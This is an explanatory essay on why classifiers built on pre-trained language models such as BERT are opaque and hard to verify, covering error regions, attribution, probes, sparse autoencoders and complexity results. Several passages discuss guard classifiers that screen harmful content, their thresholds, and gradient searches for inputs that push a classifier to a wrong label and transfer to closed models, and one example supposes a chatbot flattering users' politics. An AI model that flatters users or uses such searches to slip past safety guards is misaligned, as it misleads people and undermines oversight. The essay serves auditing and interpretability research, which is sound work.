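# Why classifiers built on pre-trained language models are opaque, and how hard it is to find where they are right or wrong

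## What the classifier computes and what an input region is

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one of a few fixed labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. Many classifiers now start from a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has already learned the regularities of a language from a large body of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on labelled examples of their own task. The finished classifier labels most texts correctly and some incorrectly, and anyone who relies on it has reason to ask which ones. To answer that, they need a description of the set of texts on which the label is right, or of the set on which it is wrong. Such a description is hard to obtain even for someone who has every number inside the model.

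### From a sentence to a label

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model that is still the textbook example. Its smaller version has 110 million parameters, the learned numbers also called weights. During pre-training, the model learned to predict masked words in about 3.3 billion words of text from books and English Wikipedia. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned this model on film reviews and now runs it on the sentence "The film was not bad."

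A tokeniser first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The sentence yields six tokens, counting the full stop. The tokeniser also adds a special classification token at the front and a separator at the end, so the network receives eight tokens. For each token, the network adds three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its place in the sequence, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second text in tasks with text pairs. The sum is the embedding, a list of 768 numbers.

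Twelve layers, alike in design but each with its own weights, then rewrite these eight vectors. A layer begins with attention. The network computes a score for every pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and forms for each position m the weighted sum

y_m = Σ_i a(m,i) · V x_i

where x_i is the current vector at position i, V is a learned matrix, and a(m,i) is the weight of position i in the new vector for position m. Through this sum the vector for "bad" comes to depend on the "not" before it. Each layer runs 12 such computations side by side, so even this short sentence produces 12 × 12 × 64 = 9,216 attention weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each position on its own, by way of an intermediate layer of 3,072 numbers.

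After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the vector at the classification token, which is the final representation of the sentence. Devlin and colleagues note that this vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning; training on the labelled task makes it one. The classification head multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per label, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. With two labels, the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Fine-tuning adds only these weights, but it also adjusts all 110 million others.

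Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, write the classifier's whole computation as one mathematical function from token sequences to a number, with an embedding at the start, scoring and pooling in each layer, and an output function at the end. The function is defined exactly, so anyone with the weights and enough time could work out the label of a given sentence by hand.

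Classifiers with two labels often use a variant of the head that outputs one number, σ(w·h + b), where h is the final representation, w and b are learned, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The program then compares this score with a threshold τ. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes three such guard classifiers, which screen another model's prompts or answers for harmful content. Their best-balanced thresholds were 0.48 for the guard built on BERT, 0.37 for the one built on GPT-2 and 0.80 for the one built on Llama-3.1-8B. Lowering the BERT threshold to 0.13 raised recall, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, from 86% to 100%, but reduced precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, from 93% to 63%. The test set held only 200 texts, and the researchers chose the lower threshold to catch every harmful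 one, so the 100% recall does not predict recall on new texts. Changing the threshold substantially changed the guard's behaviour while its weights stayed the same, so the threshold is part of the function that the classifier computes.

### Encoders, decoders and prompted models

BERT and its successors, such as RoBERTa, are encoders, in which the vector at each position can depend on the text on both sides. Models in the GPT and Llama families are decoders, which generate text from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. A developer can still attach a classification head to a decoder. The head then uses the vector at the last token, because only that vector can depend on the whole text.

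Prompted models work without a head. The developer writes an instruction, adds the text, and lets the model generate the name of a label. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* notes that an encoder with a head always outputs a valid label, whereas a decoder that generates text can output words that match no label. Other code must then decide what to do, and that code is part of the classifier. *Koa-decision* (2026) reduces the problem by giving every label a single token, so that the decision is one output token. A prompted model may also give the same text different labels on different runs, in which case one can only speak of the probability of a label, and the definitions below need adjusting. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) ran each prompted model three times per dataset, with random sampling switched off, to capture variation that remained in the providers'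 services.

The choice among these designs in 2026 depends largely on cost and on how specific the labels are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) names spam filtering, request routing and safety checks as jobs for small, fast classifiers, which can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a text-generating model typically takes 0.5 to 5 seconds. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned encoders matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, at lower cost. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, but most lost to it on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines. Both comparisons predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, and *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*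 (2026) still treats the replacement of fine-tuned models by prompted ones as an open debate.

Guard classifiers come in all of these designs. In the protocols that *AERIC* (2026) uses, the last step varies from guard to guard. For WildGuard, a program parses the generated answer into a decision. ShieldGemma gives a probability of "unsafe" under each of four policy guidelines, and the protocol takes the largest. Qwen3Guard-Stream assigns a risk level after each new token while the model it monitors is still generating text. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, while the decoder-based guards in the same comparison have 7 to 27 billion.

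### Preimages, correct regions and error regions

Let X be the set of all token sequences that the classifier accepts, and let f(x) be its label for the input x. An input region is a set of inputs that one specifies by a description instead of listing its members; some papers call it an input subspace. The most basic region is the preimage of a label k, the set of all inputs that receive this label:

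f⁻¹(k) = {x ∈ X : f(x) = k}

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition for networks with numerical inputs, usually within a bounded part of the input space. Its running example is a small network that assigns each point of a 2 × 2 square to one of four parking lots. The preimage of "lot 1" is the part of the square that the network assigns to lot 1. Finding it requires only the network, but *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) calls exact preimage computation intractable for neural networks.

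Right and wrong come in only with a specification, a statement y of which label is right for which inputs. For many inputs there may be no right label, so let D be the part of X on which y gives one. The correct region is then {x ∈ D : f(x) = y(x)}, and the error region is

E = {x ∈ D : f(x) ≠ y(x)}

The false positives of a sentiment classifier are the inputs that lie in the preimage of "positive" and that y labels "negative". A person who has the model but not y can compute the preimage but has no way to find the set of inputs that y labels "negative".

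In the parking example, y is a formula that defines the first lot as the square from 0 to 1 in both directions. Zhang and colleagues can therefore ask whether the network assigns at least 90% of that square to lot 1 and expect a definite answer. Such a formula rarely exists for text. Kezins and colleagues note that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification, and they use 10,000 toxic texts from a dataset instead.

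When the specification changes, the errors change too, even if the model stays the same. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) shows this with 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses. Guards trained for prompts or for other definitions of harm had a precision of at most 0.50 on the corpus's labels, so at least half of what they flagged counted as harmless. Harmful responses are rare in the corpus, which also lowers precision, so the change of definition can't explain the whole figure. Another result shows the effect of the definition more clearly. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labeled "malicious" were safe, so a guard that flags such a prompt is right if y is about the prompt but usually wrong if y is about the whole exchange.

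### How many inputs there are

A classifier built on BERT has too many possible inputs to run it on all of them. In Hugging Face's documentation, the standard BERT configuration has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. A paragraph is about 128 tokens long, and there are 30,522^128, or roughly 10^574, possible sequences of that length. A machine that classified a billion of them per second would need more than 10^557 years to finish. At 512 tokens, the maximum length that Kezins and colleagues set for their BERT guard, there are about 10^2296 possible sequences.

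Almost all of these sequences are gibberish, but no known formula separates the gibberish from text that people might write, and the sensible paragraphs alone are far too many to list.

### A toy classifier with 64 inputs

For example, a classifier with the vocabulary {good, bad, not, film} and inputs of exactly three words has 4³ = 64 possible inputs, few enough to check every one. It outputs "positive" if the input contains "good" and does not contain "not", and "negative" otherwise.

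Counting the preimages doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a film. Of the 64 inputs, 3³ = 27 do not contain "not", and 2³ = 8 of those do not contain "good" either. The other 19 of the 27 do contain "good", and they form the preimage of "positive". The remaining 45 inputs form the preimage of "negative".

"Not bad film" is clumsy praise, but the classifier wrongly labels it negative. It also labels "film film film" negative, but that input expresses no opinion and has no right label, so the output is neither correct nor an error. "Good bad film" could be read as either positive or negative. Nobody can state the size of the error region until someone decides how to treat such cases. If the specification covers only "good film film", "bad film film", "not good film" and "not bad film", the classifier is right on the first three and wrong on the last. Its error rate then depends on how often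 each input appears. If one review in a hundred is "not bad film" and the rest are split among the other three, the classifier is 99% accurate, but that figure doesn't show which input it gets wrong.

The toy example also shows why a change of label is a poor substitute for an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares several definitions of a successful attack, in which someone slightly alters an input x to get x′. Under one popular definition, the attack succeeds if f(x′) differs from f(x), which can be checked without a specification. Under another, it succeeds if f(x′) differs from the right label of x′, which puts x′ in the error region. The two definitions agree if the classifier was right on x and the alteration doesn't change the right label. If "not good film" is changed to "not bad film", the classifier outputs "negative" both times,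 so the attack fails under the first definition even though the second output is an error. If "good film film" is changed to "bad film film", the output changes and the attack succeeds under the first definition, but both outputs are right. A single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so it is riskier to assume that similar inputs share a right label for text than for photographs.

### What a description of a region should offer

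A list of all its members describes any region perfectly, and such a list is enough for the toy classifier. With 10^574 inputs, we need a shorter description, which can go wrong in several ways. The table compares five attempts to describe the toy classifier's preimage of "positive".

| Description | Inputs that fit | Of these, labelled "positive" | Share of the 19 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" occurs and "not" does not | 19 | 19 | 100% |
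| the first word is "good" and "not" does not occur | 9 | 9 | 47% |
| "good" occurs | 37 | 19 | 100% |
| "not" does not occur | 27 | 19 | 100% |
| the second word is "good" | 16 | 9 | 47% |

A description should first be sound, meaning that what we claim about the inputs that fit it is true of all of them. The second row is sound because all 9 inputs that fit it are positive. Zhang and colleagues call such a description an under-approximation because it lies inside the preimage. The third and fourth rows are over-approximations, which contain the whole preimage and some other inputs, so they support a different claim, that an input outside them is never positive. The last row supports neither claim.

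It is easy to write a sound description that covers very few inputs. "The input is 'good good good'" is sound but nearly useless, because it covers only one of the 19 positive inputs. A description should therefore also cover much of the region. For numerical inputs, Zhang and colleagues measure coverage by volume and improve it by joining several pieces that do not overlap. This also works for the toy classifier. Sorting its positive inputs by where "good" first occurs gives pieces of 9, 6 and 4 inputs, which together make up the preimage exactly.

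A description of an input region should also be readable, and the region should contain text that someone might write. The toy example's preimage includes text that people are unlikely to write, such as "bad good bad". *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) examines regions of vectors around the embeddings of real sentences, such as a question asking whether a chatbot is a robot. A verification program can sometimes prove that every vector in such a region receives the same label. But usually only a tiny fraction of those vectors correspond to valid sentences, a mismatch researchers call the embedding gap. It is also hard for a person to tell which sentences the region contains.

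Descriptions of error regions have to meet the same standards, but they also depend on y. The rule "'not' stands directly before 'bad'" fits eight of the 64 inputs, and the classifier labels all eight negative. That label is wrong for "not bad film" but right for "not not bad", where the two negations cancel. The rule is therefore unsound as a description of an error region, although "not bad film" alone might suggest it.

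The toy classifier is itself a short rule, so the first row of the table is sound, complete in coverage and easy to read. Nobody has written down such a rule for a fine-tuned BERT.

### White-box and black-box access

The ways one can search for such regions depend on one's access to the classifier. White-box access lets one read the architecture, the weights and all the values inside the network while it processes an input, whereas black-box access only lets one submit inputs and observe outputs. Black-box services that return probabilities along with the label provide somewhat more information than those that return only the label.

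*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for certifying machine-learning applications, stresses that whether a model is a white box or a black box depends on a person's access to it, not on the type of model. The developer of a classifier can trace every numerical operation, but a customer who uses it through a web service cannot, because the provider has restricted access. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, the encoders were white boxes to the experimenters, who could use GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only through the providers' interfaces.

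Winter and colleagues argue that with black-box access alone, one would have to test every possible input to be certain of a model's behaviour. This takes 64 queries for the toy classifier, after which its preimages are fully known, but it is infeasible for BERT. With white-box access, one can instead try to reason about whole regions of inputs at once, because the weights determine the label of every input, including those that nobody will ever submit. Winter and colleagues explicitly distinguish reading the weights from understanding the classifier, since a person can reproduce each step of the computation exactly and still find the process as a whole impossible to follow.

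## Why access to the weights does not explain the classifier

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) is the classic account of why classifiers are called opaque, and it gives three reasons. The owner may keep the model secret. The person examining it may lack the training to read code and mathematics. Or the computation may be so large, and so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. Disclosing the model solves the first problem and hiring an expert solves the second, but neither makes a computation with 110 million weights easier to follow.

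Winter and colleagues distinguish tracing a computation from understanding it, and prefer to call neural networks "glass boxes". In theory, a developer can repeat the training run that produced the weights, given the same random seeds and rounding errors. Traceability is useful in practice because anyone with the model can recompute a disputed label. The certification procedure that Winter and colleagues propose requires a correct implementation and a statistically supported minimum performance, but it does not require anyone to interpret the model. It covers only low-risk applications.

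They also advise against demanding that a model justify its decisions in words. People often justify complex decisions after the fact, and a convincing justification can be false. The same could happen with a model, so its explanations are weak evidence until some method ensures that they match what caused the label.

### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

A small network shows how a computation can be traceable at every step and still hard to describe as a whole. Suppose it receives two numbers from a short review. The number g is 1 if the review contains "good" and 0 if it contains "bad", and n is 1 if it contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The network computes

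s = ReLU(g − n) + ReLU(n − g) − 0.5

and outputs "positive" if s is above 0. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. For "good" and "not bad" the score is 0.5, and for "bad" and "not good" it is −0.5, so the network labels all four correctly.

At most one of the two ReLU neurons is on for any input. If g is larger than n, the first is on and s = g − n − 0.5. If n is larger than g, the second is on and s = n − g − 0.5. If g and n are equal, neither is on and s = −0.5. Each formula is linear, so a word's coefficient gives its influence on the score. But "good" raises the score under the first formula and lowers it under the second, so its influence has no single value for the whole network.

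*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that every ReLU classifier is made up of linear classifiers, each of which applies to its own region of inputs. Once the pattern of on and off neurons is fixed, each neuron multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so all the layers collapse into one matrix and one constant vector. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, and the network is exactly one linear classifier inside it. If the network has N hidden neurons, 2N linear inequalities describe each polytope. The paper's method, OpenBox, computes the polytope and its classifier for any given input. Collecting every polytope and its classifier would give the exact preimage of each label, meaning every input that receives the label and no others.

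The difficulty is the number of pieces, because N neurons with two states each allow up to 2^N patterns. A network with 22 hidden neurons could have about 4.2 million patterns, but Chu and colleagues found only 266 when they trained one on 20,000 points in a plane. For two small image classifiers with 10 hidden neurons each, they found 78 and 23 patterns out of a possible 1,024. The states of later neurons depend on those of earlier ones, so most combinations do not occur. These counts come from the training inputs, and other inputs may produce more patterns.

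The smaller BERT has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward networks for each token. If they were ReLU neurons, a single token would allow up to 2^36,864 patterns of active and inactive neurons, or roughly 10^11,097. The real number would surely be lower, but in the worst case every text has its own pattern, and the exact description has as many pieces as there are texts.

BERT has no linear pieces to count. Its neurons use a smooth curve instead of the ReLU function, and even with ReLU, attention would keep the model from being piecewise linear. The attention score for two positions m and i is, up to a constant factor, the product (Q x_m) · (K x_i), where Q and K are learned matrices and both vectors depend on the input. Softmax takes exponentials of the scores and divides by their sum, and the resulting weights multiply vectors that also depend on the input. Suppose the scores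 for two tokens are 0 and 1, so that their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Doubling all the vectors changes the scores to 0 and 4 and the weights to 0.02 and 0.98, which shifts the output towards the second token. The output of a linear function would only double. Freezing the attention weights at their values for one sentence gives a simpler formula, but it is exact only for that sentence.

### Features that share the same numbers

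Chu and colleagues could interpret individual linear pieces because their inputs were pictures. Each coefficient belonged to a pixel, so they could draw the coefficients as an image and recognise the ankle and heel of a boot. The 768 numbers in a BERT representation have no such individual meanings. A property of the text, such as negation, typically affects many of these numbers, and each number varies with many properties.

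One explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, a network could store praise, negation and sarcasm in two numbers by giving them directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If a text contains only praise, with strength 1, then measuring along the praise direction gives 1. Measuring along the other two gives −0.5, which a ReLU neuron turns into 0, so all three readings are correct. If a text contains both negation and sarcasm, each with strength 1, they interfere and their readings drop to 0.5. Features that rarely occur together rarely interfere, so the network can store more of them with little error.

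Inspecting the two numbers one at a time is misleading, because the first number changes with all three features. One has to find the directions that correspond to the features, and nothing in the weights marks them. Some features also need more than one direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that language models represent truth along a single direction but arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

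### Attribution and attention

The most common explanation tools score the words of the input rather than the directions, and they don't need the weights. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of one text, while SHAP divides the output among the words by a rule from game theory. Marmello's thesis, *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (2025), tested whether such tools can show what a classifier does in general. It looked for shortcuts, meaning patterns that work on the training data but fail elsewhere, in two classifiers of the RoBERTa family. One recognises the programming language of a piece of code with an accuracy above 99.9%. The other sorts web requests by type of attack and performs poorly.

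The tools were informative on single inputs. The second classifier had labelled a "remote file inclusion" attack as "directory traversal", and LIME gave much of the weight to the word "filename". When Marmello deleted that word, the label changed to "other". The deletion tested the explanation directly, so it is good evidence about that one request.

A pattern in a few explanations may not hold for the classifier as a whole. Hand-made examples suggested that the code classifier relies on keywords. In a Python function with a variable named "end", LIME found that this was the only word that counted towards Ruby, where it is a keyword. Marmello then averaged LIME's word scores over 360 real samples. Keywords were among the top five words for only two of the six languages, and most of the top words were names that occur in very few programs, such as "MockTracer". The average is a crude measure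 because a word that appears once can rank first, so the result does not prove that keywords are unimportant.

Attribution can be wrong even about the input it explains. Chu and colleagues compared LIME with the exact linear classifier for small ReLU networks. On images of coats and pullovers, LIME's simple model made very different predictions from the network, and some of its predicted probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1. White-box access also allows attribution by gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input number changes. In a ReLU network, the gradient of the score before softmax is the same throughout a polytope, so it describes a whole region, but in a transformer it can differ from one point to the next.

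Attention weights specify how much each position contributes to another, but a large weight does not guarantee a large effect on the output. A large a(m,i) only means that much of the vector V x_i enters the sum, and that vector may be close to zero or go unused by later layers. After the first layer, x_i also contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on the position of "film" may not reflect the word "film" itself. The 9,216 weights for "The film was not bad" also apply only to that sentence, because the model computes new weights for each input.

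### Probes and concept directions

Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, on a larger model's representations to find out whether they contain some piece of information. If a probe can tell from a sentiment classifier's representations whether a review is about a comedy, those representations contain the genre, but the classifier may not use it. Suppose the final representation has two numbers, p for sentiment and q for genre, and the head computes 1 × p + 0 × q. A probe can read the genre perfectly, but changing q never changes the label. To show that the classifier uses the genre, researchers have to change that part of the representation and see whether the label changes.

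A failed probe is in some ways more informative than a successful one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier can predict from the chatbot's internal representations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to treat the two differently. Testing a set of its answers would give weaker evidence, because other prompts might reveal a difference. But a failed probe only rules out the forms of information it could have detected. A linear probe can miss information that no flat boundary separates, and any probe can miss information that appears only on texts outside its test data.

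Unlike probes, concept activation vectors connect a concept to the label. The researcher collects examples of a concept, such as comments in code, and trains a linear classifier to separate their representations from those of random examples. The direction that separates them is the concept vector. The researcher then measures whether moving a representation in that direction would raise the score of a given label. The result covers many inputs, so the method is attractive for describing general behaviour.

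The concept-vector method did not work for Marmello's classifiers. It needs inputs of equal length, so the thesis tested cutting them, padding them and averaging over their tokens, with 30 runs for each concept. After cutting or padding, no concept vector passed a strict test against random vectors. Some passed after averaging, but their meaning was doubtful. In one layer, none of the five tokens that responded most strongly to the "comment" vector belonged to a comment. The vector for directory traversal did not respond to a request that plainly contained this attack. A lack of data may partly explain the failure for the attack classifier, which had only about 50 examples of each concept. But the code classifier had thousands of examples, and its vectors were no better.

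### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors can only find concepts that a researcher thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for directions by itself. It converts a representation x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = g(Wᵀx + b),  x̂ = Dz + b′

W, D, b and b′ are learned, and the function g sets most entries to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while z stays sparse. Each entry of z is called a feature and has its own direction, a column of D. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

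*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which 8 are active for each token. That is too many features for a user to look through, so the tool ranks them by what the classifier does on the articles that activate them. For example, a user can find the features associated with science articles that the classifier labels as business. One feature was active on sports statistics, and the classifier was usually right about articles containing them.

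The texts that activate a feature form an input region, as defined in the previous section. This region has an exact definition: a text belongs to it if running the classifier up to the chosen layer and applying the autoencoder gives an entry above zero for at least one token. That definition is as hard to understand as the classifier itself. The name "sports statistics" is easy to understand, but a person inferred it from a few examples, and it may not fit the other texts that activate the feature. Five doctoral students ran into this problem when they tried the tool. When a user copied a snippet from the examples into the test box, the feature did not always respond the same way, because its value also depends on the rest of the article. Some features had no clear meaning, and some of the students doubted the quality of the autoencoder.

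If autoencoder features matched the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to train new classifiers on its representations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with 113 two-label datasets and the language model Gemma-2-9B. They trained five ordinary kinds of probe on the representations and others on small sets of autoencoder features. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. They did this once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without.

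With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly when these probes were available. Autoencoder features also brought no average improvement when training data was scarce, one label was rare or some labels were wrong. The researchers had expected them to help more in these harder conditions, because a small set of meaningful features might protect a probe from overfitting. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

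The names of the features helped explain some of these failures. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room". Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's score on the altered texts by 0.024 in AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. But simple methods without autoencoders were about as good at finding misleading patterns and faulty labels in the datasets.

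These studies test new probes on a general language model, so they do not settle whether autoencoders can explain an already fine-tuned classifier. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) used linear probes and simple word statistics as its baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, an apparent advantage of features pooled over all tokens shrank once ordinary probes could also use all tokens. According to the survey, positive results elsewhere need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers and baselines. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a useful control for such work, a probe on 20 randomly chosen active features.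 If that probe does as well as one on 20 selected features, the high accuracy of the selected features is little evidence that the selection method works.

Marmello's thesis applies autoencoders to finished classifiers, where they gave the best results of the tools it compared. The 55 autoencoders found features for access keywords such as "public" and "private" and for tokens typical of database attacks. Marmello tested four features by removing up to 50 of the tokens that activated each one most strongly. This changed more labels than removing random tokens did.

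The meaning of the features was less clear than their names suggested. One that seemed to stand for the error keywords "throw" and "raise" also responded to "end" and "def", and removing the tokens it responded to strongly affected the label "Ruby". Deleting a token changes everything the network computes from it, so the experiment shows that the tokens matter to the label, but not what the feature itself contributes. Training the autoencoders also took several days, and analysing a single feature took several minutes.

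Even an excellent set of features may be incomplete. Hindupur and colleagues show that each autoencoder design can find only concepts with a certain layout. In the ReLU design, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. The TopK design, which Kerrigan and colleagues used, keeps a fixed number of features for every token. It suits concepts that differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions, but truth and the days of the week take up different numbers. In experiments with synthetic data and with the internal values of real models, autoencoders missed concepts that did not fit their design. A classifier may therefore still use a user's dialect even if the list of features contains nothing about it.

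### Replacing the head with a readable classifier

Another approach is to change the classifier instead of explaining it. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) keeps the fine-tuned network up to its last representation and replaces the head with a simpler method. One version gives a new text the most common label among the training examples with the nearest representations. Another uses a decision tree, and a third groups the training examples into clusters and assigns the label of the nearest cluster. In every version, a user can see the training examples that determined the label.

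The replacement caused little loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues tested three language models on detecting toxic speech and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Only 6 of 48 scores for toxic speech differed significantly from those of the original classifier, and 3 of the 6 were better. On the second task, 13 of 48 differed significantly. For most purposes, then, a readable method can replace the original head.

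The two classifiers can have similar accuracy but make different errors. With the DeBERTa model on toxic speech, the decision tree lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but recall fell by nearly 12 points while precision rose by almost 6. The new classifier missed more toxic texts and raised fewer false alarms. Su and colleagues stress that the examples explain the new classifier, not the original network.

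Nearest neighbours also let people contest a label by pointing to the data behind it. For every test text, Su and colleagues could find a set of training examples whose removal would change the label. The median size of that set was 211 examples for toxic speech and about 78 for the other task. When they used clusters instead of nearest neighbours, the medians were 6,377 and more than 140,000, too many for a person to review. They removed the examples only from the last step, after the network had learned its representations from the full training data, so the experiment does not show what the network would have learned without them.

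The representation is as opaque as before. A user can see that a harmless joke was labelled "toxic" because its five nearest neighbours are insults, but not why the network gave the joke a vector close to theirs. With a single nearest neighbour, the vectors that receive a given label form a union of cells with flat sides, like the polytopes of a ReLU network. But to find out which texts fall into those cells, one still has to run them through all twelve layers of a model like BERT.

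### What auditors gain from the weights

The weights do not explain a classifier, but auditors may still need them. Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need white-box access. They call unsubstantiated Google's 2021 claim to the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. As far as was publicly known at the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had mostly been limited to submitting inputs and observing outputs.

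The main argument for access to the weights is that it makes failures easier to find. An auditor with white-box access can use the gradient to see which changes to an input would push the score towards the wrong label. Text complicates this because a token cannot change by a small amount. Search programs therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, or they alter the embeddings and then look for the nearest real tokens. The results often look like gibberish that human testers would rarely think of. Auditors can also alter the internal representations directly, which makes some failures easier to find, but the altered representations may not correspond to any real text, which limits what these failures prove.

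Some of these advantages are smaller for language models than for image classifiers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that several black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that some of the most effective attacks use prompts written by people. Attackers have also used the gradients of an openly available model to find inputs that also worked against closed models such as GPT-4. White-box searches are still useful because they find different kinds of failure, and combining methods tends to reveal more than any single method.

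The case for interpretability is more tentative. Nobody can query every input to rule out failures, but thoroughly understanding the internal computation could in principle provide evidence that a whole class of failures does not occur. Casper and colleagues cite detailed analyses of networks on simple tasks, but they call extending this work to large models an open problem and the available methods imperfect. Later results with sparse autoencoders and concept vectors support their caution.

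Giving auditors access to the weights also creates a risk that the weights leak. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms at the developer's offices, confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing, and interfaces that run an auditor's programs on the model without releasing its weights. They also want auditors to see the training data, the documentation and the results of internal tests. For a text classifier, these may matter as much as the weights, because the weights don't specify which labels are right. The closest thing to a specification is often the guidelines that human annotators followed.

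Each failure that a gradient search finds is only one of the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the search finds nothing, that set may be empty, or the search may have missed its members. Only a proof that covers every input can show which is true, and access to the weights makes such a proof possible in principle, given enough computation.

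## How hard the exact question is to compute

For several idealised kinds of network, computer scientists have worked out how much computation it can take to prove a claim about all of a classifier's inputs.

### Running the classifier and searching its inputs

Running a classifier on one text takes little computation. The number of scores in an attention head grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 256 tokens needs four times as many scores as a text of 128. Computer scientists usually call a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input.

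It is much harder to find out whether the classifier labels any text "positive". Adding a token to the input adds little to the computation BERT needs for one run, but it multiplies the number of possible texts by 30,522. If we already have a candidate text, a single run shows whether it gets the label. Otherwise, we have to search for such a text or find an argument that covers all texts at once. Researchers call the question of whether such a text exists the satisfiability problem, after a similar problem in logic. The emptiness problem is the same question in reverse: whether the preimage of "positive", the set of all texts that receive that label, is empty.

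Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by the time or memory that a program needs to answer them in the worst case. Six terms matter here:

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, such as a text that the classifier labels "positive".
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such evidence. One positive text, for example, refutes the claim that all texts are negative.
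- NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence and the time to check it may grow exponentially.
- EXPSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with an exponential amount of memory, which may take doubly exponential time.
- A question is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly.

A question is hard for a class if every question in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete for the class if it is also in the class. Most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time program can answer an NP-complete question, but nobody has proved it. There is such a proof for questions that are hard for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE.

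### Building a network from a logic formula

The standard NP-complete question is 3SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three parts each, such as "a or b or not c". Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, translate any such formula into a ReLU network. They write true as 1 and false as 0, so that the clause "a or b or not c" becomes

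1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + 1 − c))

The sum a + b + 1 − c counts the parts of the clause that are true. If at least one part is true, the sum is at least 1, so ReLU gives 0 and the output is 1. The sum is 0 only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and then the output is also 0.

The network contains one such unit for each clause and adds up their outputs. It accepts an input if the total equals the number of clauses. One of the paper's examples has four variables and three clauses:

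(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

The total is 3 for 10 of the 16 possible inputs, so the formula is satisfiable. We can turn the network into a text classifier by having it read texts of four words, each "yes" or "no", so that "no yes no yes" makes b and d true. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 possible 300-word texts, but the network still needs only a few neurons per clause and is quick to build. So a fast program that could tell whether any given ReLU network accepts at least one input would also solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

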